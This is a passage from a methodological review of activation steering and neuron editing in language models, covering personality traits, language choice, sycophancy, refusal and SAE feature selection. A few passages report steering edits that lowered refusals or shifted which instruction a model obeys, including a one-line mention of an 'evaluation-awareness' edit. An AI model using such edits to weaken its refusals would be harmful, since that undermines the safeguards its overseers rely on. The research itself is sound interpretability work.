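Training the directions in sequence worked much better and did less damage to the text. It also lowered the cosines between them, but that may not be why it worked, because each new direction was also suited to the altered activations it would be applied to. The results table in Hoppe and colleagues omits Openness and Conscientiousness, the traits that were supposed to stay the same, so it is good evidence that several edits can work together but weak evidence about spillover.

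### Forecasting side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured spillover on a much larger scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen 2.5 model towards about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness or empathy. Another model then scored the replies, about 128,000 per steered model, on 67 behaviours.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs showed a reliable side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. In a small control, random directions moved it by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction can't account for the side effects.

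About 64 per cent of the variation across these effects followed one pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. Steering towards initiative, for instance, also produced more examples. In replies without steering, the strongest pattern accounted for only 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in scores, so the judge's habits are unlikely to have created the pattern seen under steering. Many different internal changes seem to affect the text in a similar way, as one would expect if later layers merge them.

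The cosine between two steering directions was a poor guide to their side effects. Even the best version of the measure explained at most 23 per cent of the variation. Part of the problem is that cosine is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. Steering one Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of concepts with reliable effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had effects of opposite sign.

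Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently:

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j \cdot (W v_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering direction for behaviour $i$, and $r_j$ is the weight vector of a probe that detects behaviour $j$ a few layers later. The matrix $W$ predicts the residual vector at the probe's layer from the vector at the steered layer. Ong and colleagues estimated $W$ from fewer than 2,100 ordinary, unsteered replies per model. The forecast first estimates how the change made by steering will look at the probe's layer, and then how much it will raise or lower the probe's score.

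For the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. It predicted size less well. A list of the behaviours that tend to change under any steering was better at identifying the largest effects, but making that list requires running the steering experiments first. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, well below the 0.79 to 0.91 that the reliability of the measurements would allow. Replacing $W$'s estimate with the actual shift after steering helped only a little, so most of the error came from the probes.

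The measurements depend on scores from a language model acting as a judge. A second model largely agreed with those scores. But when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 important behaviours, the order of the ratings matched the judge's closely enough to meet the paper's standard for only four of the behaviours.

Ong and colleagues tested only steering directions. To forecast the effects of editing neurons in one layer, one could replace $v_i$ with the sum of the changes the neurons make through their write vectors. Harada and Hamada could have used this forecast to check whether boosting the Agreeableness neurons in layer 16 was likely to favour Extraversion too. Its accuracy would be doubtful, though, because boosting moves the activations far from those on the ordinary text used to estimate $W$.

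## Measuring control by labels

The Big Five experiment measured output control by which domain name Llama 3 gave the highest probability. Label tests like this are easy to run and give a clear result on every trial. But the label describes a statement, not the model's own behaviour, and its probability depends on how the researchers worded the options as well as on the concept they edited.

### A quiet person still counts as Extraversion

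The BFI-2's low-end statements have the same labels as its high-end ones. "Starts arguments with others" belongs to Agreeableness, "Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up" to Conscientiousness, and "Is relaxed, handles stress well" to Negative Emotionality. When people fill in the questionnaire, the scorer reverses their ratings on these statements, so agreeing with "Is sometimes shy, introverted" lowers a person's Extraversion score. The label test doesn't include this reversal, so an edit can pass whether it pushes the model's representation of the person towards sociability or towards shyness.

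The method for choosing neurons also favours the topic over the trait. Suppose a neuron tracks outgoingness perfectly, ranking the six outgoing statements first among the 60 and the six quiet ones last. Its average precision is

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{12}\left(6 + \frac{7}{55} + \frac{8}{56} + \dots + \frac{12}{60}\right) \approx 0.58$$

A neuron scores 1 if it ranks all 12 Extraversion statements first, whether they describe shy or talkative people. The top 30 per cent therefore probably includes some neurons that respond to statements about outgoing people and some that respond to statements about quiet ones, and boosting raises both. Their effects might add up on the topic label but cancel in the model's own manner. Even a perfect score on labels would therefore be weak evidence that the same edit could make the model more outgoing.

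Researchers could check this by also asking the model whether each statement describes someone high or low in the domain, and reporting results separately for the two kinds of statement. They could also report results for individual statements, because some resemble statements from another domain. For example, "Rarely feels excited or eager" counts as Extraversion and "Often feels sad" as Negative Emotionality, but people who agree with the BFI-2's statements about depression tend to score lower on Extraversion. Weak steering might be enough to change the label of such a statement but not of "Values art and beauty".

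### Turning a name into a score

Harada and Hamada describe the answer as a single token, but Llama 3's tokenizer splits text at spaces and hyphens, so the names "Negative Emotionality" and "Open-Mindedness" each take at least two tokens. The score is presumably the probability of the name's first token, though the paper doesn't specify this.

The probability of a label's first token can be misleading because other answers may begin with the same token. If the model was about to write "Openness", some of that probability could count towards "Open-Mindedness", a less common name for the same domain. "Neuroticism", the more common name for Negative Emotionality, would not count towards any label.

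Scoring the whole name also requires choosing whether to adjust for its length. Suppose one label is a single token with a probability of 0.6, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. The short label scores higher on both the first token (0.6 against 0.4) and the whole name (0.6 against 0.34). But researchers often average the log-probability per token so that long names aren't penalized for their length. The long label then scores higher, with a geometric mean probability of 0.70 against 0.6.

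The test also compares only the five label tokens, so one of them always ranks first, even when all five are unlikely. An edit might leave "Extraversion" with a probability of 2 per cent, the other labels with less, and an unlisted word with most of the rest. The test would count this as "Extraversion", although the model would have written something else. This could easily happen when an edit sets a third of a network's neurons to extreme values. Measuring the total probability of the five labels before and after the edit would show whether it had.

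Models can also favour a label because of its wording or its place in the list. Harada and Hamada don't mention shuffling the list of names in their prompt. If "Extraversion" came first, as it does in the paper's list of domains, its position might help explain why so many answers shifted towards it.

Changing the answer symbols can separate an edit's effect on a concept from its effect on the word for that concept. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) recommends keeping the intervention fixed while remapping the answers. In the Big Five task, one could replace the domain names with arbitrary letters, explain in the prompt what each letter stands for, and reassign the letters between trials. If an edit towards Extraversion still produced the letter for Extraversion, it would have done more than make the word "Extraversion" more likely.

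### What an undirected edit would score

An edit can hit its target by accident. Suppose it makes a share $c$ of statements lose their true label, and each of these lands on one of the other $K-1$ labels with equal probability. Then

$$\mathrm{TSR} = \frac{c}{K-1}, \qquad \mathrm{Spillover} = \frac{c\,(K-2)}{K-1}$$

With five labels, this gives the one-to-three ratio that suppression alone came close to in the probe test, and the TSR can't exceed 0.25 even if every statement loses its label. With two labels, spillover is impossible because any statement that changes label must take the target label. So a TSR of 0.5 is much more impressive with five labels than with two.

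The edits towards Extraversion did well by this standard. Those towards Agreeableness and Negative Emotionality produced about as many hits as spillovers, but even that is three times the ratio of hits to spillovers expected from undirected changes.

But the changed answers may not spread evenly across the other labels. For example, an edit that damages the network in no particular direction might leave 20 of 100 statements about Negative Emotionality with their original label, move 50 to "Extraversion" because the model tends to fall back on it, and move 10 to each of the other three labels. These answers would give a TSR of 0.5 and a spillover of 0.3 if the target were Extraversion, but a TSR of 0.1 and a spillover of 0.7 if it were Agreeableness.

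This example also shows the limits of explaining the Big Five results by a default label. The example reproduces the success rate for Extraversion, but it predicts far more spillover than hits for Agreeableness, whereas Harada and Hamada found about as many of each. Their Agreeableness edits therefore probably did push towards the right label, unless "Agreeableness" is also a default label.

To settle this, researchers need each label's default probability, which they can estimate with a neutral statement or by averaging over a balanced set. They also need a matched random control, because a damaged model may have different defaults from an intact one.

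*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) has a good example of such a control. It compares each selected edit with five random edits that make the same kind of change to the same number of units in the same layers, but exclude the selected units. For several models, the selected edit produced fewer repetition loops than any of the random ones. But in a model called E2B with thinking mode on, 2.1 per cent of outputs still had loops after the selected edit, compared with an average of 1.3 per cent after the random edits. Four of the five random edits did at least as well as the selected one.

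Five random draws are enough to expose a failure like that but not to establish a success, because an edit with no special effect would beat all five about one time in six. Lowering that chance to one in twenty takes 19 draws. For large edits, it also helps to match the length of the vector that each edit adds to the residual stream, since editing the same number of neurons can add vectors of very different lengths.

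### Which statements to count

Excluding statements that the model already labeled wrongly before the edit can change the TSR. Harada and Hamada report doing this only for the probe. Suppose 48 statements come from domains other than Extraversion. Before the edit, the model labels 36 correctly, labels 6 "Extraversion" and gives 6 another wrong label. After the edit, it labels 24 "Extraversion": 15 that it had labeled correctly, the 6 that already had that label and 3 that had another wrong label.

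The plain TSR is 24 out of 48, or 0.50. Subtracting the 6 that needed no edit gives a net gain of 18 out of 48, or 0.375. Counting only statements that were correct at baseline gives 15 out of 36, or 0.42. These numbers measure different things, and a table of each statement's label before and after the edit would let readers calculate all of them.

Filtering also has drawbacks. The model tends to be confident about the statements it labels correctly, so steering may affect them less than average. If the probe and the model make different mistakes, keeping only the statements each gets right would also leave two different sets. The fairest comparison between probe and label would use the statements that both the probe and the model get right.

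### More probability, but the same language

A label test records only the top-ranked label, so it can miss a real change among the others. In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured both the top label and changes among the others, with the aim of stopping models from answering in the wrong language, such as English when the user has asked for Japanese.

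The researchers ranked neurons by average precision (AP) for a target language and took the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000. The bottom neurons are also informative because their activations are unusually low on that language. The researchers then fixed each of the 2,000 neurons at its median activation on texts in the language. Four instruction-tuned models answered questions and summarised news articles in six languages. Every prompt named the language to use, and a language detector classified the responses.

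Xie and colleagues report that wrong-language output fell by only 0.83 per cent on average, but the 48 changes in their main results average about 2.5 percentage points. Without the two results for the multilingual model BLOOMZ on Japanese, the average is about 0.8, so the published figure may exclude them. The effect is small either way, and it varied widely. Of the 48 combinations of model, task and language, 29 improved, 13 got worse and 6 stayed the same.

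| Model and task | Wrong language before | Wrong language after |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, Japanese questions | 72% | 25% |
| BLOOMZ, Japanese summaries | 85% | 46% |
| BLOOMZ, Indonesian summaries | 13% | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B, Chinese summaries | 18% | 31% |
| Llama 2 7B, Japanese summaries | 100% | 98% |

The average understates what the method can do, because in 10 of the 48 combinations the model used the wrong language at most 1 per cent of the time to begin with, which left almost nothing to correct. But a low starting error rate doesn't explain the result for Llama 2 7B, which had the most room to improve on Japanese summaries and hardly changed.

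To examine this case more closely, Xie and colleagues counted how many of the 20 most probable tokens at each step of generation were in the target language and noted the rank of the highest one. Most of the changes in these measures favored the target language. But the program always picked the most probable token, which was usually still not Japanese, so the output stayed in the wrong language. Checking the probabilities would have shown an effect where the language detector showed almost none.

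It is unclear how close the edit came to succeeding, because even a move from 19th to 18th place counts as upward. Xie and colleagues suggest combining the edit with other ways of picking tokens. Random sampling would sometimes pick lower-ranked tokens, but the researchers also cite earlier work in which more random sampling made models mix up languages more often.

The edits also changed more than the language. On Japanese questions, Llama 3 switched to the right language in 10 per cent of answers and to a wrong one in 6 per cent. But 19 per cent of answers moved closer in meaning to a reference answer and 18 per cent moved further away, so many must have changed in content without changing language. Even BLOOMZ's large improvement looks smaller by this kind of standard. It now wrote in Japanese, but most of its answers were not good. Its word-overlap score on Japanese questions rose from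 0.02 to 0.05, while Llama 3 scored 0.14 without any edit.

In a further test, Xie and colleagues left out neurons that the target language shared with English and set the English neurons to zero. Llama 3's wrong-language rate on Chinese summaries rose from 4 to 38 per cent. They conclude that filtering out the overlap doesn't help, but the test changed two things at once, and the zeroing may have caused the increase. Rahmanisa and colleagues found that setting English neurons to zero usually made the English answer more likely.

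### A distinction that moved neither labels nor bets

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, compared a readout, a label and a behaviour for the same concept. They started from the realization effect, the finding that human gamblers tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open (a "paper" loss, such as a fall in the price of a share they haven't sold) than after one they have settled. They asked whether Gemma 3 4B represents this distinction and uses it when choosing a bet.

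They subtracted the average activation on paper scenarios from the average on realized ones, using 756 matched pairs. At layer 18, the realized scenario scored higher along the resulting direction in 91 per cent of another 756 pairs. The same was true in 81 per cent of the 324 pairs they later used to test behaviour, so the distinction was readable there too.

For the behavioural test, the model had to give a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. Steering towards "realized" at four strengths raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs. Steering the opposite way also raised it, by 12 francs, although reversing a direction that controlled risk-taking should reverse its effect. The median change was zero at every strength for both wagers and risk preferences, so no more than half of the answers went up and no more than half went down.

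In the label test, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify each scenario as REALIZED or PAPER. They compared the probabilities of the two labels, adjusting for label length and the model's prior preference between them. The share labelled REALIZED was 0.140 without steering, 0.198 with steering towards "realized", and 0.120 with steering the other way. Both changes were in the intended direction, but the increase amounts to only about 38 of 648 scenarios.

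The label test was also a poor measure. Even without steering, the model was right only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Over all three conditions, it labelled 86 per cent of the paper scenarios correctly but only 17 per cent of the realized ones, because it nearly always answered PAPER. The adjustment for prior preference had evidently not removed this bias. If Walsh and Barkett recalculated the adjustment under steering, as their description suggests, it may also have removed part of the effect they were looking for.

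Two other problems make the label result hard to compare with the wager result. The label test used a direction calculated from all the scenarios, including the test scenarios, whereas the wager test used the direction calculated from the 756 training pairs. The software also added the classification instruction twice to some prompts. Walsh and Barkett treat the label result as diagnostic only, which seems right.

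The wager test required the model to return exactly two whole numbers, but at the negative steering strength 222 of 648 answers did not comply. The failure rate varied with the AI model that had written the scenario, from 21 per cent for scenarios by GPT-5.4 to 49 per cent for those by Claude Sonnet. The overall pattern was the same when the analysis included only well-formed answers. However, this restriction may select the answers that steering disturbed least, so researchers should report format failures as a finding and not just discard them.

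Walsh and Barkett think the direction tracks the meaning of a scenario but doesn't affect which number the model chooses. They reject the idea that the steering was too weak, because they expect even a weak push to have the opposite effect when its sign is flipped. That argument is not convincing, because the effect of a push that is too weak would be mostly noise, and noise wouldn't reliably reverse. They also tested only one layer and changed only the last token. The result is good evidence that this edit fails, but other edits could still work.

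### Forced choices and open text

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used a test closer to personality than a domain label, in which Llama 3.3 70B chose statements to describe itself. To find steering directions, they had the model answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and then used linear regression to find directions in its activations that predicted the characters' scores.

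In the forced-choice test, the model saw five outgoing statements, such as "I make friends easily", and five reserved ones, such as "I don't talk a lot", and had to pick the five that fitted it best. Steering more strongly along a direction based on activations averaged over the prompt moved its choices steadily from reserved to outgoing. Directions taken from the prompt's last token did not work reliably, even though that was the token being steered. The test was only partly new, because half of the statements had also appeared in the questionnaire that produced the directions.

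The effect disappeared when Frising and Balcells added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt. The model's answers then fitted the description at every steering strength. A forced-choice result without competing context may therefore be weak evidence of how steering would affect a deployed chatbot, whose developer has usually described its character in a system prompt.

They also applied the directions to open questions, such as "Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision". They read the answers and saw little change, but they didn't score them, and the published samples give only one story per strength. Any two stories from the same model will differ, so a reader can't tell a small effect of steering from chance. Some of the questions, such as one about the primary colours, also leave little room for personality. The study is therefore much stronger evidence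 for an effect on forced-choice answers than for the lack of one on open text. Bhandari and colleagues did find large changes in Big Five traits when they steered a smaller Llama model and had a judge score its interview answers.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate or understate how much steering changes open text. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested published steering directions for several behaviours in both formats. Steering for refusal strongly raised the choice of the refusing option but did not increase refusals in open text (a change of −0.13, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18). Steering for sycophancy showed no gain on the original multiple-choice measure, but sycophancy in open answers rose by 1.11 points. Three AI judges scored the open text, and their ratings correlated at 0.93 with human ratings on 180 answers.

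*How Far Can You Steer?* also found that multiple-choice results carried over to open text for some behaviours only. It gives these average scores for the target behaviour in open answers:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy behaved as intended. Steering could make refusals rarer but not more common, and pushing in either direction increased hallucination.

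### Broken text that passes the test

The hallucination scores may partly reflect damaged text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge can mistake for hallucination, so it has the judge score quality separately. *How Far Can You Steer?* removed 12 of 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each never ended, but an answer can end and still be damaged.

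Checks by a fixed rule can also mislead. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied prompts in which the developer's system message and the user's message make opposite demands, such as present and past tense. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10 per cent of these conflicts. A probe of the model's activations predicted which message the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 97 per cent. Predictions based only on which instructions were in the prompt and how they were phrased reached 80 per cent, so the probe should be compared with that baseline rather than with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

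They then tried to make the model follow the system message more often, using four of the conflicts and 768 generated answers per setting. A small program checked which instruction each answer obeyed. One setting scored 0.276, about twice the unsteered rate, but 98.3 per cent of its answers were repetition loops. The program counted about 212 answers as obeying the system message, but only about 13 of all 768 were not loops, so at least 199 of the apparent successes were loops.

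To avoid this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues label each answer for quality and calculate

$$\text{genuine score} = \frac{\text{genuine answers that follow the system}}{\text{all genuine answers}}$$

Steering worked by this measure. Averaging four probe directions, one per conflict, and adding the result at layer 12 raised the score from 0.132 to 0.530. The gain was uneven across the eight arrangements of the instructions, with the score reaching 0.97 for one and staying near the floor for two. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 0.156, which is further evidence that a direction's detection accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it steers.

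The genuine score also has a weakness, because it excludes broken answers from the denominator. If an edit breaks 90 of 100 answers and 6 of the remaining 10 follow the system, the genuine score is 0.6, although only 6 per cent of all answers are intact and follow the system. The score therefore needs to appear next to the share of answers that are intact.

The program can also mislabel fluent text. In one example, the system message asked for present tense, the user message asked for past tense, and the question was how to save money. The steered answer began "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money", which is in the future tense. The program counted it as a success because it checked mainly for signs of the past tense and classified text without them as present tense. Balp-Straffon and colleagues had already revised 19 of their 41 pairs of checks after inspecting answers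 by hand, and they published this example as a warning.

### What to report

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) asks researchers to state which properties the output must have before they call steering a success. Its own stricter evaluation found that a popular steering method worked less well than earlier reports had suggested. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* goes further and matches each kind of claim to the evidence it needs. Adapted to edits of neurons, and compared with the Big Five experiment, the requirements look like this:

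| Claim about the edit | Evidence needed | Big Five experiment |
|---|---|---|
| It raises the target label's score | Change in the target's logit relative to the true label's, compared with random edits of the same size | Not reported |
| It makes the model choose the target | Every label before and after the edit, and each label's default probability | Success and spillover after the edit, in charts |
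| It moves the concept, not just a word | The same edit with the labels renamed and shuffled | Not tested |
| It changes behaviour | Open text, scored by someone who doesn't know which answers come from the edited model | Left to future work |
| It leaves the model intact | Share of broken or off-format answers, and performance on unrelated tasks | Not reported |

The logit change is the easiest of these to add, since the researchers already have the numbers. If the layer 16 edit moved the logits almost enough to change the output, that would suggest trying a stronger edit, whereas if the logits did not move, that would suggest trying different neurons or values.

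In the Big Five task, each of the 60 statements can serve as a trial for four different targets, which makes 240 trials, but these trials are not independent. A statement whose label is easy to change for one target will probably be easy to change for the others. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole statements, each with all its trials. Researchers should also choose the layer, the number of neurons and the steering strength on one set of statements and report the success rate on another, because the best of many settings will have an inflated success rate on the statements used to choose it.

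## Interventions that do change generated text, and whether success can be predicted

Some neuron edits greatly change open-ended text. The strongest example uses the same model and personality domains as the label test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the Big Five, but the edited model answers questions in its own words. Its apparent personality clearly changes.

### Expert units in GPT-2

Suau and colleagues had already steered free text with units chosen by average precision. For each of a concept's top-ranked units, they took its highest value in each sentence about that concept and averaged these peaks. They then held the unit at that average at every token while GPT-2 was writing, which is a stronger edit than holding it at its average value across all tokens in those sentences.

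They gave GPT-2 Large the opening "Once upon a time" and fixed more and more of the units for "bird". The sample with 40 fixed units didn't mention birds. With 60 the text mentioned house sparrows, with 80 it described "chicken-like air wings", and with 200 it mostly repeated the word "bird". Even 200 units are only 0.05 per cent of the 414,720 that Suau and colleagues considered. (That total is more than twice the number of MLP neurons in the model, so it includes other parts of the network.)

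These are single samples, so they can't show how often the edit works. The researchers measured this for gender. They had GPT-2 Medium continue each of 1,037 openings, such as "The nurse said that", 100 times at every strength, and compared how often it wrote "she" or "her" with how often it wrote "he" or "his". Fixing a median of about 15 units for "woman", or 4 for "man", made the two equally likely. Openings with a stronger initial bias needed more units. At the point of balance, the text had a median perplexity of 65 to 70 under another language model, compared with 83 to 85 for FUDGE, an earlier method that adjusts the output probabilities with a separately trained classifier.

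The choice of units mattered too. In the two openings tested, fixing the top 30 units made the intended pronoun more likely than fixing any lower-ranked group of 30 or random sets of 30. So editing a few units can change the output. Pronouns are fairly easy to change, though, because both "he" and "she" are plausible after most of these openings. The method also failed to remove a concept from the text when the units were set to zero.

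### Personality in open answers

In *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) changed how Llama 3 expresses the Big Five personality traits, using a method they call NPTI. To find the neurons for a trait such as extraversion, they had the model answer thousands of questions about everyday dilemmas twice, once with a prompt describing it as extraverted and once with a prompt describing it as introverted. They then measured the share of tokens on which each neuron's gate had a positive output. A neuron counted as supporting extraversion if this share was more than 10 percentage points higher in the extraverted answers, and as opposing it if the share was more than 10 points lower. This selected about 20,000 neurons.

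If $s_j$ is the gate's output, $\delta_j$ the difference between the two shares and $q_j$ the neuron's 95th percentile, the edit sets

$$s_j^* = \begin{cases} s_j + 1.4\,f(\delta_j)\,q_j & \text{if } \delta_j > 0.1\\ \min(0, s_j) & \text{if } \delta_j < -0.1\\ s_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad f(\delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(|\delta|-0.15)}}$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 60 per cent of tokens in extraverted answers and 45 per cent in introverted ones. Then $\delta$ is 0.15 and $f$ is 0.5, so the edit adds 0.7 times the neuron's 95th-percentile activation. Because the edit adds to the neuron's activation instead of replacing it, the neuron still varies with the text, and the gated block's other branch still sets the sign of its contribution.

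Deng and colleagues tested the edited model on about 90 new questions per trait, without a personality description in the prompt. ChatGPT rated each answer from 1 to 5 for the trait and for fluency. The trait scores below add the average for inducing a trait to the average for inducing its opposite, so the maximum is 10:

| Method | Average over the five traits |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 |
| Editing neurons | 9.43 |
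| Prompt with a detailed personality description | 9.43 |
| Prompt with one adjective | 8.39 |
| Adding a steering vector at one layer | 8.20 |
| Adjusting attention heads | 6.93 |

The neuron edit scored lowest on Openness (8.50) and highest on Neuroticism (9.92). Five people also ranked the answers to 200 questions. The average ranks for the neuron edit (2.27), the detailed prompt (2.32) and fine-tuning (2.37) were too close to put the three in order. Adjusting attention heads ranked well behind them, at 3.40.

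The comparison doesn't include a score for the unedited model. But if the judge treats introversion as the reverse of extraversion, a model that didn't respond to steering would get about 6 (for example, 4 for extraversion and 2 for introversion), so 9.43 is a large effect. The ablations Deng and colleagues describe don't include random neurons. The scoring partly makes up for this, because general damage to the network would be unlikely to make answers very extraverted with one edit and very introverted with the reverse edit.

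Raising the multiplier above 1.4, or lowering the threshold to include more neurons, increased the trait score but made the text less fluent. The edit also slightly lowered scores on most standard tests, with the largest drop when the model was steered towards neuroticism and began to express doubt about its answers. The method beat both kinds of prompt on all five traits in a Qwen model, but in Mistral 7B the one-adjective prompt did better on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness.

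### Why these edits work better than the label edit

The experiments differ from the label test by Harada and Hamada in almost every part of the design:

| | Expert units (gender) | Personality neurons (NPTI) | Big Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for choosing neurons | Sentences with and without the concept | The model's own answers in opposite personalities | 60 questionnaire statements |
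| Neurons edited | About 15 (0.007%) | About 20,000 (4%) | About 137,600 (30%) |
| Change | Overwrite with a typical peak | Add to supporting neurons, switch off opposing ones | Overwrite with an extreme value |
| Timing | Throughout generation | Throughout generation | First generation step |
| Outcome | Pronouns in a continuation | Judged open answers | One of five labels |

The number of neurons edited can't explain the weaker result, because the label test edited the most. Researchers have tested the size and strength of edits separately within each method. Past a certain point, larger edits mostly damaged the text.

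The most important difference seems to be the examples each method uses. Harada and Hamada's ranking favours neurons that respond to a trait as a topic, while Deng and colleagues' contrast finds neurons that behave differently depending on whether the model is writing like an extravert or an introvert. In the same model, most of Deng and colleagues' personality neurons are in the deeper layers, whereas Harada and Hamada's most selective neurons cluster in the early and middle ones.

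The label result depends on a single token, so editing only the first step can't have weakened it. In open text, an edit applied at every token can affect many sentences. Suppose it raises the probability that a sentence sounds outgoing from 10 to 30 per cent. If the sentences were independent, the chance of at least one outgoing sentence in an eight-sentence answer would rise from 57 to 94 per cent. In practice, the model continues from what it has already written, so one outgoing sentence makes others more likely. The evaluation-awareness edit that lowered refusals had the same advantage, because it covered every token.

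The tasks also differ in how much evidence the prompt contains against the edit. A question about whether to approach an influential stranger at a party does not specify the model's personality. The label prompt contains a statement such as "Worries a lot", which is evidence for the correct answer, and the edit has to override it. Frising and Balcells found that steering no longer changed Llama's self-description once the prompt described a character, which suggests that such evidence can outweigh the edit.

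No one has tested the choice of examples, the timing or the type of outcome separately. Both Big Five experiments used the same model, so a simple first step would be to run the label test with Deng and colleagues' neurons and have a judge score open answers after boosting Harada and Hamada's. If Deng and colleagues' neurons had the larger effect in both tests, the selection method would be the likely cause of the different results. If both sets changed open answers but not labels, the likely cause would be the task.

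### Features that detect and features that write

Work on sparse autoencoders gives more direct evidence that selection matters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Each vector belongs to a feature, and the feature's activation is the amount of that vector in the current state.

Like a neuron, a feature has a pattern of inputs that activate it and a vector that it adds. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each side its own score. They first multiplied the feature's vector by the unembedding matrix, a technique known as the logit lens, and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list:

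$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{top activating tokens that are on the list}}{\text{all top activating tokens}}$$

For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the listed token that ranked highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

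For any token ranked near the top of a large vocabulary, the bracketed term is almost 1, so the output score nearly equals the gain in probability.

The two scores were rarely high for the same feature. In two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. A feature in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as though it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair", and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

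The few features with high scores on both sides behaved more like the "primary" feature. One that responded to "contact" mostly made the model generate "lenses". Boosting a detector can therefore make a model respond as if a concept had appeared in its input, and the model may then generate something else. Average precision is closer to the input score than to the output score. If the same holds for neurons, boosting good detectors of statements about Extraversion might not make the model generate "Extraversion".

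Arad and colleagues then steered short continuations with each feature and counted the listed tokens. Without selection, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding features at random made no difference. Selection also helped within the later layers alone, so depth doesn't fully explain the improvement. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

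AxBench, a steering benchmark, is a more independent test. A language model judges whether each text contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and these judgments are combined into a score from 0 to 2. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but this is relative to scores published with the benchmark. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting the model scored about 1.07. The filtered averages also exclude concepts whose features fail the threshold, and a developer who needs one of those concepts would still have no good feature for it.

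### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

People often choose features because they are easy to describe. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models to test whether interpretability predicts how well steering works. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

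Kendall's coefficient between the rankings of autoencoders by interpretability and by steering performance was 0.298, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The coefficient is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The rankings compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether the easiest feature to describe within one of them is also the best to steer with.

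Wang and colleagues also proposed a new way to select features. They measure how sharply the model favours its top $k$ tokens,

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

and pick features that change this number most when amplified. They used $k = 1$, so if the top token's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9, $C_1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.11. The steering scores were:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
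|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report a 52.52 per cent improvement over the output score, but that figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. The scores in their table are 41, 37 and 13 per cent higher than with the output score. They also tried several groups of features for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best, which could make their method look better than it is.

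The measure works surprisingly well given that it doesn't depend on which tokens become more likely. In Shafran and Geva's terms, it is closer to capacity than to alignment. Many features may fail because they hardly change the output, the same problem that causal probes address. After this selection, Kendall's coefficient between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

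### Linear accessibility

Selecting features by the output score requires running each edit once. A cheaper test would use only the unedited model. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes one called linear accessibility. It applies the logit lens to the residual vector at each layer, as if that layer were the last, and counts how often the correct answer comes first:

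$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{\text{prompts whose correct answer has the highest logit at layer } \ell}{\text{all prompts}}$$

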